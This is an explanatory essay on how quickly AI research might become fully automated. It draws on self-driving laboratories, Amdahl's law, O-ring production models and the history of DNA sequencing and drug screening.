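# What laboratory automation suggests about how fast AI research can be automated

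## Automated laboratories, AI research and the question of partial automation

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving AI systems. It consists of developing ideas, writing code, running training and evaluations, and deciding what to do next. AI models now do much of this work. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude was writing more than 80% of newly merged code by May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. This is partial automation, because people still do the remaining steps and the work cannot be finished without them. Under full automation, the process would run and keep improving its output without needing a person at any step. The question is how long full automation will take if machines already do most of the steps.

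Chemistry and biology laboratories are one place to look for evidence about how fast AI research can be automated, because machines took over some of the steps there long ago. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) reports that the first published system to optimize a chemical reaction on its own appeared in 1988. A robotic arm moved the materials, an instrument tracked the reaction by the light it absorbed, and software adjusted the reaction time or the quantity of one ingredient to raise the yield. Nearly four decades later, people still work in the most advanced automated laboratories. The same may not hold at AI companies, whose experiments run on computers, so it helps to compare what an experiment involves in each place.

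### One experiment in an automated laboratory

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make protein more cheaply. The project used cell-free protein synthesis, which relies on the extracted contents of cells (the lysate) instead of living cells. The lysate is mixed with DNA and many salts, sugars and other chemicals, and small changes in the proportions can matter a lot. The test protein glows green, so a mixture's brightness shows how much protein it has made.

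GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, first designed plates of 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 different mixtures, each in four copies, plus controls. A checking program rejected designs the equipment could not carry out, for instance because a volume was out of range. Since some designs failed, the team generated twice as many as it needed.

People then did most of the preparation, making up the chemicals and loading them onto the system. Ginkgo's staff had also written the protocols, the instructions that drive the instruments. The team chose not to have GPT-5 write them.

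Robotic arms and a track then carried the plate between instruments that dispensed the buffer, the variable ingredients, the DNA and the lysate. The plate sat in an incubator at 30°C, usually for 20 hours. A plate reader measured the glow, and software converted the readings into grams of protein per litre by comparing them with wells of known concentration. GPT-5 received the results, wrote a notebook entry interpreting them, and designed the next batch.

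One plate takes about a day. The six rounds, each with dozens of plates or more, took six months. During that time, people diluted some stock solutions because identical wells were giving different results, bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA and the lysate. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, compared with the previous record of $698. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the continued need for human oversight of protocol improvements and reagent handling as one of the project's limitations.

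### One experiment in an AI company

AI companies publish less about individual experiments, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the general process using six phases from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics better from a different mix of training data.

Someone first decides whether the idea deserves people's time and compute, the processing capacity for training, running and testing models. The researcher then designs a comparison, choosing what to change, what to hold fixed and what result would count as a success. The next step is to assemble the new data and write the training code and an evaluation to measure mathematical skill. One small model is trained on the old mix and another on the new one, while a person or a program watches for crashes. Someone then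 checks whether the second model scores higher, and whether a bug or a lucky run could explain the result. The researcher reports the result, and colleagues decide whether to drop the idea, test it at a larger scale or put it into the core training run, which produces the company's next main model.

AI agents, meaning models that can write and run code over many steps, now work in all six phases. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Similarly, Anthropic says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing a dead end.

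### Automation and autonomy

In an automated laboratory, programmable machines carry out experimental steps under software control. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026) distinguishes several types. In the simplest, a person carries samples between stand-alone instruments, such as a liquid-handling robot. A workcell joins several instruments with a robot arm or track and runs them from one scheduling program. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. Ginkgo's linked instruments form a large workcell, and connecting GPT-5 to them made a self-driving laboratory.

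A self-driving laboratory differs from a workcell because it can make choices, not because it has more robots. *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* (Canty, Koscher and colleagues, 2023) defines automation as making a process happen without human intervention, and autonomy as the use of feedback and adaptive decision-making to let a system choose how it acts.

A laboratory can be highly automated but have little autonomy, or the reverse. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, gives the example of a robot that changes samples a hundred times a second in a rigidly scripted order, which is highly automated but has no autonomy. In the opposite case, an algorithm picks every experiment and a person carries it out by hand. This is why Canty and colleagues write that autonomy is "not the pinnacle of automation".

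Their own platform at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mixes the two. It searches for dye-like molecules by predicting candidates, planning their synthesis, making and measuring them, and updating its predictions. When a problem arises in a step, the control programs can add steps to the workflow. The designers also included a mode in which a person takes over a task from a machine, because people are sometimes more efficient. They say autonomy also makes the system harder to manage and scale, and reduces its raw throughput.

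### The five-level scale

Researchers often rate laboratories on a scale of autonomy adapted from the one for self-driving cars. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* compares the investigator to the driver and the laboratory equipment to the vehicle. Tobias and Wahab present a version of the scale with five levels.

| Level | What the system does | What people still do | Example |
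|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted operation | Single, defined tasks | Nearly everything else | Liquid-handling robot |
| 2. Partial autonomy | At least one intellectual step, such as planning a protocol | Most of the thinking and bench work | Aquarium, a workflow planner |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Cycles of experiment and interpretation, each informed by the last | Supply hypotheses, deal with anomalies | A mobile robot chemist |
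| 4. High autonomy | Also generates protocols and revises hypotheses | Supply the first hypotheses, goals and plans | Adam, which studied yeast genes |
| 5. Full autonomy | The whole scientific method | Set broad goals, maintain and restock | None yet, in their judgement |

The scale is convenient but a poor guide to how much work people do. At Level 3, people help only with anomalies, but a laboratory with one anomaly a month gets the same label as a laboratory with one an hour. Even at Level 5, people do the maintenance and restocking, so a laboratory could reach the top of the scale without being fully automated.

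A single number also merges physical and intellectual work. Tobias and Wahab describe an alternative that scores hardware and software separately and then combines the scores. Under this system, Level 2 includes laboratories whose staff would do very different work: in one, robots run an entire workflow but people choose every experiment, while in another, a computer chooses the experiments, cycle after cycle, and people do all of them by hand.

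Raters also disagree with each other. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* places the mobile robot chemist in the table at the fourth of five levels. Tobias and Wahab put the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, at Level 4, while Le Houx uses it to illustrate Level 5. Fox and Martens also point out that a well-run workcell at Level 2 of their own scale may be more useful to its users than a fragile Level 4 prototype.

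To see what people still have to do, it seems better to look directly at where they step in. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* classifies systems this way. In a "piecewise" system, a person transfers data from the instruments to the algorithm and the algorithm's choice back to the instruments. In a "semi-closed-loop" system, the algorithm and the equipment communicate directly, but a person must still perform some of the steps.

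### Where people come back in

Five terms describe the places where an automated process slows down or needs someone.

A bottleneck is the step whose capacity or duration limits the output of the whole process. For a single plate in the protein experiment, the bottleneck was the 20-hour incubation, so a dispenser working twice as fast would hardly bring the result forward. Capacity also mattered. Smith and colleagues report that incubations sometimes stretched to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy.

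Integration means making separately built instruments, programs and data formats work as one process. Instrument makers have no common standard for control software, so Canty and colleagues had to hand-code the details of each operation on their platform.

Even a well-integrated system encounters exceptions, which are events that its own rules cannot resolve. A typical example is a clogged tube. Fox and Martens note that experienced technicians deal with clogs routinely, while automated platforms can be brittle when a tube clogs. The MIT platform's control software explicitly provides for exceptions. After each operation, it receives one of four kinds of reply: success, equipment busy, an error the system can recover from, or an error that needs a person.

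A handoff, by contrast, is a planned point where work passes between a machine and a person, as when Ginkgo's staff loaded chemicals for the robots and later unloaded the used plates. Machines can still be left waiting at a handoff, even though nothing has gone wrong.

Verification comes last, and it means establishing that a reported result is true and means what it is said to mean. Two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed over the six rounds were flawed. In one, an error in converting units left every well with only glucose and ribose from the list of ingredients, and no protein formed. Someone unaware of the error could have taken those wells as evidence against the intended recipes, which the machines had never mixed. Good results also needed checking, so people re-tested leading mixtures by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where more oxygen reaches the reaction. The cheapest mixture made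 about 3 grams of protein per litre in tubes and about 0.3 in the 384-well plates, so the record price of $422 a gram applies to the tubes.

### Why forecasters care about the gap

AI research could move at a very different pace once it is fully automated. As long as some steps need people, the research can go only as fast as people complete them. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. If no step needed people, each improved AI system could immediately start work on its successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. Compute would still limit the pace, even though human working hours no longer did.

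A forecaster could know exactly when AI will do most of AI R&D and still not know how much longer it will take to do all of it. The length of that gap matters a great deal. If it is short, governments and companies will have little time to prepare. It also affects human control. A person who must approve a training run can refuse, but once no step needs a person, that check exists only if somebody deliberately keeps it.

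In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI intends that system to work under human supervision, so meeting the target would not necessarily amount to full automation.

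The last steps to be automated are also unlikely to be typical. In *Automating the Practice of Science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) name four things that make a scientific task hard to automate: poor or scattered inputs, heavy computation, complex hardware and a goal that is partly a matter of opinion. Hardware matters for loading a robot with chemicals, but scattered inputs and a debatable goal look like the bigger obstacles to automating the choice of a research direction at an AI company.

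It is difficult to measure how far the automation of AI R&D has come. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls economists' usual tools for tracking automation too imprecise, and presents a list of more than 60 tasks in frontier AI research as a more precise alternative. But even a detailed count of automated tasks does not show how fast the whole process runs, because that depends on how long the remaining tasks take.

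## How much faster a process gets when only some steps are automated

If machines take over only some steps of a process, the remaining steps limit how much faster the whole process can get. The standard formula for this limit comes from computing. Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, was arguing against machines with many processors working in parallel (Amdahl 1967). About 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as managing data, and these seemed to have to run one after another. Amdahl estimated that even if a specialized machine cut the housekeeping by half or a little more, parallel processors could make it only five to seven times faster.

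### Amdahl's law

The 1967 paper has no equations, but its argument is easy to turn into one. Let the whole process take 1 unit of time before anything changes. Call p the fraction of that time spent on the steps that machines will speed up, and s the number of times faster those steps become. The other steps still take 1 − p, while the faster steps now take p/s. The total speed-up, S, is the old time divided by the new time:

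S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a process takes 100 hours, and machines do 90 of those hours' work 10 times faster, so that p = 0.9 and s = 10. The 90 hours shrink to 9 and the other 10 don't change, so the process takes 19 hours, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if the machines needed no time at all, the process would still take 10 hours, so automating these steps can't make it more than 10 times faster.

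| Share of the original time that machines speed up (p) | Those steps 10 times faster | Those steps 100 times faster | Those steps take no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

Automating the last few percent of the work matters more when the machines are very fast. Raising the automated share, p, from 90% to 99% multiplies the total speed-up by about 1.7 if the machines are 10 times faster than people, and by about 5.5 if they are 100 times faster.

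The variable p is a share of time, not the share of tasks that machines do. The 80% of merged code at Anthropic that Claude writes is not a value of p, because researchers also spend time on things other than writing code. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) considers a case in chip design where writing the code that describes a circuit takes 20% of the time. Writing that code 20 times faster makes the whole job only about 1.23 times faster.

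For whole fields, p is usually a guess. The essay *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* supposes that AI could speed up 90% of the work in pure mathematics but 30% in commercial aviation, where people must still build prototypes, test them and satisfy regulators. Those guesses would limit the overall speedup to 10 times in mathematics and about 1.4 times in aviation.

### A drug-design cycle

Chemists developing a drug repeatedly design a molecule, make it, test it and learn from the results. *Toward Accelerating the Entire Design–Make–Test Cycle with AI* analyzes a typical 35-day cycle, using timelines from AstraZeneca and the wider industry.

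| Step | Days at present | Design 100 times faster | Making and testing twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Make | 21 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Test | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Learn | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 35 | 33.02 | 19.5 |
| Time saved | | About 6% | About 44% |

Speeding up design a hundredfold saves much less time than doubling the speed of making and testing compounds, because design took only two days. The long times for making and testing are realistic. According to *Query Matters*, a new compound takes about six chemical reactions on average, often at well over a day each, and a large company's in-house tests usually take up to a week.

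But this calculation covers only one cycle, and developing a drug takes many. Beal (2015) points out in *Bridging the Gap* that the total time to engineer a living organism is the number of cycles multiplied by the time per cycle, and that better designs reduce the number of cycles. Suppose a project needs 12 cycles of 35 days, or 420 days. If better design software shortens each cycle by only 6%, to about 33 days, but also halves the number of cycles, the project takes 198 days, less than half as long.

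The essay on the design cycle reports that the drug discovery company Exscientia found drug candidates in 12 to 15 months, against an industry average of 4.5 years. It made 150 to 250 compounds for each candidate instead of the usual 500 to 1,200. *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* describes another drug, INS018_055, for which chemists made fewer than 80 compounds, at least 92% fewer than in a traditional project. The review warns that the saving may not carry over to other drugs.

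### When people change the process

Amdahl's law applies to a process whose steps, order and intended output stay fixed, but people often change the process when they get faster tools.

People with a faster process may use it to produce more instead of finishing the same work sooner. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes three physics simulations run on a 1,024-processor computer at Sandia National Laboratories. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence, so Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed problem size, would limit the speed-up to somewhere between 110 and 200 times. Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times because he let the problem grow with the computer. Scientists with a bigger machine run more detailed simulations, and the sequential work, such as loading the program, hardly grows. If sequential work takes up 1% of an hour-long run on all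 1,024 processors, one processor would need about 1,014 hours to do the same run.

This doesn't refute Amdahl's law, since the original, smaller simulation would still finish no sooner than the law allows. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI agents. Extra agents can take on more routine problems at once, but they can't shorten the part of a new problem that a person has to think through. Similarly, in Ginkgo's protein experiment, a plate of 384 wells gave GPT-5 far more information than a single well would have, but the results didn't arrive any sooner.

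Running more experiments in parallel can substitute for choosing experiments well only up to a point. Beal gives the example of engineering a cell to make five enzymes, with ten options for each of two control sequences per enzyme. Including the possible arrangements of the genes, this gives about 38 trillion designs. Testing 10 billion at random would cover less than 0.03% of them, whereas working out the right option for one of the ten control sequences would rule out 90%.

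People can also skip a step or replace it with something cheaper. Drug companies can choose molecules from catalogues of compounds that suppliers already know how to make, so there is much less uncertainty in the making step. They can also calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to its target instead of measuring it. According to the essay on the design cycle, these calculations work well enough to replace some experiments on closely related molecules, but not tests in cells or animals. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on it.

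Reorganizing the work can remove delays that nobody had counted as a step. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a start-up called Capable, which announced that it could go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. Capable also built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. The essay's point, which seems right, is that the speed came from the laboratory and not from AI. But the example also suggests that much of the usual delay was waiting, which a company could remove if it had a reason to.

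Finding these reorganizations takes effort in itself. *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 start-ups, some of which learned how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. The start-ups that learned this found 44% more uses for AI than the rest. Harvard's D^3 research institute notes that all the start-ups received AI tools and technical training, so the difference came from knowing where to apply them.

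The order of the steps matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm in which a person must check AI's output before using it in a step of their own. The person checks once if AI does three steps in a row, but three times if those steps are scattered. It can therefore make sense for the firm to give AI a step that people do better, to avoid a handoff in the middle. The gains come in jumps, when AI becomes reliable enough to do more steps in a row between checks. Demirer and colleagues also found that the steps done by AI in documented business processes cluster together more than chance would predict.

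All of these changes can make Amdahl's law underestimate the speedup, but the law can also overestimate it because it assumes the remaining steps take as long as before. Wang points out that an AI agent can generate more chip designs than the testing software and engineers can check. If a queue builds up, the number of designs that pass review can fall even as the number of proposals rises.

### When one bad step spoils the product

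Amdahl's law also leaves out quality. Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) models production in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the whole product. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but exploded because cold weather made its O-rings malfunction.

In Kremer's model, the quality of a task, q, is the average fraction of the product's full value left after that task. With n tasks, the fraction left at the end is q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. Ten tasks at 99% quality preserve about 90% of the value, but ten at 95% preserve only about 60%. If nine are perfect and the tenth is at 50%, half the value is lost. More work of the same quality doesn't help, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. In the protein experiment, for example, good work by the robots could not save the plate that a units error ruined.

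Kremer also considers tasks done in sequence, where a late mistake wastes all the work before it. In the model, the most reliable workers then do the last steps. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure before he painted the face and hands.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, ask what happens when machines take over some of the tasks in such a process. Their main addition is that people can spend the time they save on the tasks they still do, and so do them better. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the model. A worker has h hours and n tasks, and the quality of each task is the hours spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. A machine does k of the tasks at a fixed quality, θ. The worker divides the hours equally among the others, so the value of the output is:

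θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a worker has eight hours, four tasks and a productivity of 1. Without machines, the worker spends two hours on each task, does each at a quality of 2, and produces output worth 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If machines do two of the tasks at the same quality, the worker can spend four hours on each of the other two, and the output is worth 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the machines' quality were only 1, half the worker's original quality, the output would still be worth 1 × 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. If it were below 1, the output would be worth less than without automation.

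For the same case, Amdahl's law predicts that if machines do half the work instantly, the worker finishes the same product in four hours instead of eight, a speed-up of two. The law doesn't account for quality, so it can't show the loss from a fast but careless machine. Gans and Goldfarb instead predict that the worker makes a better product in the same hours, as long as the machine is good enough. They also find that firms may automate several tasks at once, even if the machines improve gradually, because automating one task changes the value of automating the others.

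In this model, partial automation raises the standard a machine must meet to replace the worker altogether. If machines of quality 2 do three of the four tasks, the worker spends all eight hours on the last one, and the output is again worth 64. Giving that task to a machine of quality 2 as well would bring the output back down to 16. To avoid a loss, the machine would need a quality of 8.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. In the model, quality is proportional to time, but a researcher who spends eight hours on a decision instead of two probably won't make it four times better. Firms also gain more from automating the last task in a job than an earlier one, because they need the worker until that last task is automated. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that a firm might spend $10 million to automate the only task left in a job, but not to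 automate one task out of 20.

### Lasting and temporary bottlenecks

The limit in Amdahl's law, 1/(1 − p), describes a process at one moment. Whether it still applies a few years later depends on the kind of bottleneck. Some bottlenecks last because nobody can shorten or bypass the step, while others exist mainly because nobody has yet had enough reason to fix them.

Automating some steps can strengthen the case for automating the rest. In the 100-hour process above, removing the 10 hours of human work would at first have saved 10% of the time. Once machines have cut the other 90 hours to 9, removing the same 10 hours saves 53% of the 19 hours that remain. An engineering project to remove them may then become worth paying for, so money and effort tend to move to whatever is still slow.

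Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, discuss a protein-engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays. Its researchers thought better planning could cut that to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks, so most of the six months was avoidable waiting. More generally, Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that future AI could speed up physical tasks by up to 25 times and cognitive tasks by up to 100 times, but they warn that biological processes that can't be sped up may keep research well below those figures.

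People can also keep a bottleneck on purpose. For example, a company might require a person to approve each large training run, though competition might pressure it to drop that rule.

It is hard to tell in advance whether a bottleneck can be removed. Amdahl wrote of past bottlenecks in computers that "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks", but noted that engineers had overcome them one after another. Yet the share of computing work spent on housekeeping had barely changed in ten years. Beal calls the time needed to test a living organism an "immutable bottleneck", because the organism's biology sets it, but suggests that tests outside living cells could be around ten times faster. Even those tests involve some waiting, such as the incubation in Ginkgo's cell-free experiment.

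## Where the delay moved in DNA sequencing and drug screening

Lasting bottlenecks are easier to recognize in hindsight. In both DNA sequencing and drug research, machines made one step hundreds or thousands of times faster or cheaper, and decades of records show what happened to the rest of the process.

### Reading the first human genome

DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds. A human genome has about three billion bases. The Human Genome Project, an international effort that announced an essentially complete sequence in April 2003, read DNA in short, overlapping pieces because it had no machine that could read a whole chain from end to end.

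Laboratory staff broke the DNA into fragments and inserted them into bacteria, which copied the fragments as they multiplied. Robots picked out bacterial colonies and dispensed the liquids for reactions that made further copies of each fragment. These copies stopped at different points, and a coloured dye marked the last base of each one. A sequencing machine sorted the copies by length in a hair-thin tube, so the order in which the colours passed a laser gave the order of the bases. Software turned the colours into text, estimated how likely each base was to be correct, and joined overlapping pieces. People kept the machines supplied and resolved the gaps and ambiguities the software left.

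*Why Should a Genome Be Protected?* dates the first automated sequencer to 1986 and describes it as hundreds of times faster than earlier methods. But each read, or sequenced piece of DNA, was only 500 to 600 bases long, so covering a human genome six times over, the usual standard for these machines, took more than 30 million reads.

The Human Genome Project cost $2.7 billion over 13 years. According to *Personalised Medicine*, that money also paid for technology development, mapping, sequencing other organisms and ethics research. Sequencing a second human genome with 2003 technology would have cost up to $50 million.

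### The fall in the cost of sequencing

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. The first and last figures below come from DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the NHGRI series, and the middle two come from *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016).

| Date | Cost of sequencing a human-sized genome |
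|---|---|
| September 2001 | About $95 million |
| 2008 | $340,000 |
| 2015 | $4,200 |
| May 2022 | About $500 |

The cost fell by a factor of about 190,000 in just over 20 years. If it had halved every two years, in line with Moore's law for computer chips, it would have fallen by a factor of about 1,300. The steepest drop began in January 2008, when the centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of fragments at once. Ultima Genomics was offering a $100 genome by 2022, according to *Multi-Omics Profiling for Health*.

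Sequencing also became much faster. In 2008, Baylor College of Medicine reported the complete genome of James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. The sequencing had taken two months, according to *Gene editing in the context of an increasingly complex genome*. Laboratories can now sequence a patient's genome in as little as five hours.

### From reading DNA to interpreting it

The official series covers the labour, chemicals, machines and initial data processing needed to produce the sequence. It leaves out assembling the reads, finding where a genome differs from others, and working out what the differences mean.

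The new machines initially made some of this work harder. Their reads were only about 75 to 150 bases long, and NHGRI assumes that they must cover the genome 30 times instead of six. That means between 600 million and 1.2 billion reads per genome. But by then analysts could match each read to its place in the existing reference genome, a step known as alignment, instead of assembling each human genome from scratch.

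By 2011, the computing was cheap but the interpretation was not. These were the approximate costs of a research project that sequenced one human genome:

| Step | Cost in 2011 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the sample | $100 or more | Hours to days |
| Preparing and sequencing the DNA | $6,500 | 11 to 12 days |
| Storing and aligning the reads | $40 | Half a day |
| Listing the differences from the reference genome | Under $75 | One to two days |
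| Further analysis for the project | Over $100,000 | Months |

By the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, free sequencing would have made this project only about 6% cheaper.

Davies presented a case that shows why interpretation took so much work. A young boy with a severe inflammatory disease of the intestine had undergone more than 100 operations. In about 2010, researchers sequenced his exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, for about $75,000. They found 16,000 variants. One of them, in a gene called XIAP, explained the disease and led his doctors to give him a bone marrow transplant.

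To find the one variant causing an illness, analysts have to discard errors, estimate what each remaining variant does to the body, and then decide which effects could explain the illness. In 2010, this could require a team of geneticists, computational biologists, pathologists and physicians. Confirming the answer in cells or animals could take weeks or months more.

Some people disputed that analysis had become the main expense. *The cost of doing sequencing* (2010) put the analysis of a human genome at about $2,300, roughly a tenth of the cost of producing the data. That covered computing, storage, and an analyst and a developer each spending a tenth of their time on it for two weeks. A later post on the same blog, *Congratulations on reaching the 1000 genome* (2012), argues that people who quote $100,000 for analysis are confusing research with clinical testing. A cancer researcher tries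 to learn something new about the disease, while a clinical laboratory mostly looks for things researchers already understand.

Later data from clinical laboratories support this distinction. *Cost of exome analysis in patients with intellectual disability* found that sequencing made up 88% of the cost of a French diagnostic test in 2018, and cites two earlier studies that put it at 74% and 78%. *The complete costs of genome sequencing* found that sequencing consumables alone made up 68% to 72% of the total cost in a British laboratory. Interpretation became the main cost of open-ended research, but sequencing still cost more in these routine tests.

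Software has shortened the computational steps far more than the interpretation. Muir and colleagues found that the time to align reads had fallen roughly in line with Moore's law over 40 years. Early programs compared two sequences base by base, which was far too slow for a whole genome. Later ones first build an index of the genome, like the index of a book, and look up each read in it. Better lossless compression also shrank the data files by about 30%.

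The people who interpret the results are harder to speed up. Muir and colleagues point out that a laboratory can replace a sequencing machine with a more expensive one that handles more data, but can't keep doing the same with its analysts. Universities responded partly by hiring more analysts.

Cheap sequencing still changed biology greatly. The main public archive of sequence data was created in 2007 and held almost 4 quadrillion bases by 2016. By then, the number of species with a sequenced genome was growing exponentially, and scientists had described nearly 150 kinds of experiment that used one manufacturer's machines. Biologists mostly used the faster machines to do more work, as Gustafson's physicists did with their larger computer.

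### Making and testing more drug candidates

Drug companies also sped up an early step in their research. In high-throughput screening, robots put a different compound in each of many small wells, along with a protein involved in a disease. A detector then measures which compounds affect the protein. Chemists try to improve the most promising ones, or "hits", before testing them in animals and then in people.

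Screening on this scale needs a large supply of compounds, which combinatorial chemistry can provide. Chemists join one building block from each of several sets, in every possible combination, instead of making molecules one by one. Three sets of 20 building blocks, for example, give 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 molecules.

Scannell and Bosley (2016) quote estimates in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that combinatorial chemistry increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. High-throughput screening cut the cost of testing compounds against proteins tenfold from the mid-1990s. Working out a protein's three-dimensional shape, which helps chemists design molecules that fit it, came to need at least 1,000 times less labour than 50 years earlier.

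Yet drug research as a whole became much less productive. The number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall in total. In 2012, Scannell and three co-authors named this trend "Eroom's law", which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

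*Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* (Scannell) notes that drug approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, while spending per drug kept rising. Drugs approved per dollar is a crude measure, because it counts a drug with a marginal benefit the same as one that transforms treatment. But a hundredfold fall is too large to dismiss as a problem with the data, and several financial measures also declined.

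### Why a better test can matter more than a faster one

Scannell and Bosley explain how productivity could fall even as screening got much faster. An early test is meant to predict which compounds will work in patients. How well it does so is its predictive validity, which they measure as the correlation, ρ, between compounds' test scores and their eventual results in people. A test with a ρ of 1 ranks compounds perfectly, while choosing by a test with a ρ of 0 is no better than choosing at random.

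In their model, each compound has a test score, Y, and a true clinical quality, R. Both follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. A company takes a compound forward if Y is above a threshold, y, and the compound turns out to be good if R is above another threshold, r. The share of the company's picks that are good is then:

P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

Screening more compounds lets the company set a higher y, because enough compounds will still score above it. A better test raises ρ.

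Suppose 1% of all compounds are good, and a company screens 100 compounds for each one it takes forward, using a poor test with a correlation of 0.1. The model gives these results:

| Correlation with clinical result | Compounds screened per pick | Share of picks that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 3.4% |

Raising the correlation by 0.1 helps more than screening 100 times as many compounds, because a compound's expected clinical quality is its test score multiplied by the correlation, ρ. If the company screens 10,000 compounds per pick, its average pick scores about 4 standard deviations above the mean on the test. With a correlation of 0.1, that pick's expected quality is only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, and a good drug needs about 2.3. If the company screens 100 compounds per pick with a test whose correlation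 is 0.2, the average pick scores about 2.7, but its expected quality is higher, at about 0.53.

More screening is most useful when the test is already good. If the correlation starts at 0.4, about 9% of picks are good. Ten times more screening raises this to about 14%, slightly more than the 13% from improving the correlation to 0.5. Scannell and Bosley say that a 0.1 gain in correlation beats a tenfold increase in screening over much, but not all, of the range they studied.

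Adding more tests does not easily make up for a weak one. In one of their examples, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good compound for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, require screening 70 compounds to find a good one, and a smaller share of the compounds that pass are good. A second test can even make the picks worse if it mostly agrees with the first but poorly predicts what happens in patients.

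Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average test got worse over time because drug companies needed the best tests less after succeeding with them. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so companies used them to find effective drugs. Once the patents expired, those drugs became cheap, and companies had less reason to look for new ones. Research moved towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the tests are poor. These tests can stay in use for decades, partly because they never lead to a cure that would make them unnecessary.

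Drug companies had only a weak incentive to build better tests, even though speeding up most of a process should give people a reason to work on whatever is still slow. A company can patent a new molecule, but if it develops a better test and uses it to find a new way of treating a disease, competitors can copy the approach as soon as a clinical trial shows that it works. Managers can also measure throughput much more easily than predictive validity. Scannell reports that about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials as of 2018, chosen with laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considers inadequate.

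### Other explanations, and the change since 2010

The model shows that a small decline in the quality of tests could have cancelled out very large gains in speed, but not that this happened. Measuring predictive validity precisely would mean giving people large numbers of compounds, including ones that had failed the earlier tests, so there is no historical record of it to compare with the fall in productivity.

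There are several other explanations, which could all be partly true:

- **Competition from old drugs.** More than 90% of US prescriptions are now for cheap generic drugs, up from about a third in 1994. A new drug has to improve on them to be worth its price, even if discovering drugs is no harder than before.
- **Harder projects.** Riccaboni (2012), in *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?*, considers a shift in the mix of projects that companies take on.
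- **Unreliable biology.** *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark findings in cancer research, which succeeded for only six. A company that starts from a false finding can screen perfectly against a protein that has little to do with the disease.
- **Stricter rules and business decisions.** In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried new drugs on patients in ways that would be unacceptable today, which was probably a fast way to learn what worked. Companies also abandon some drugs at a late stage for purely economic reasons.

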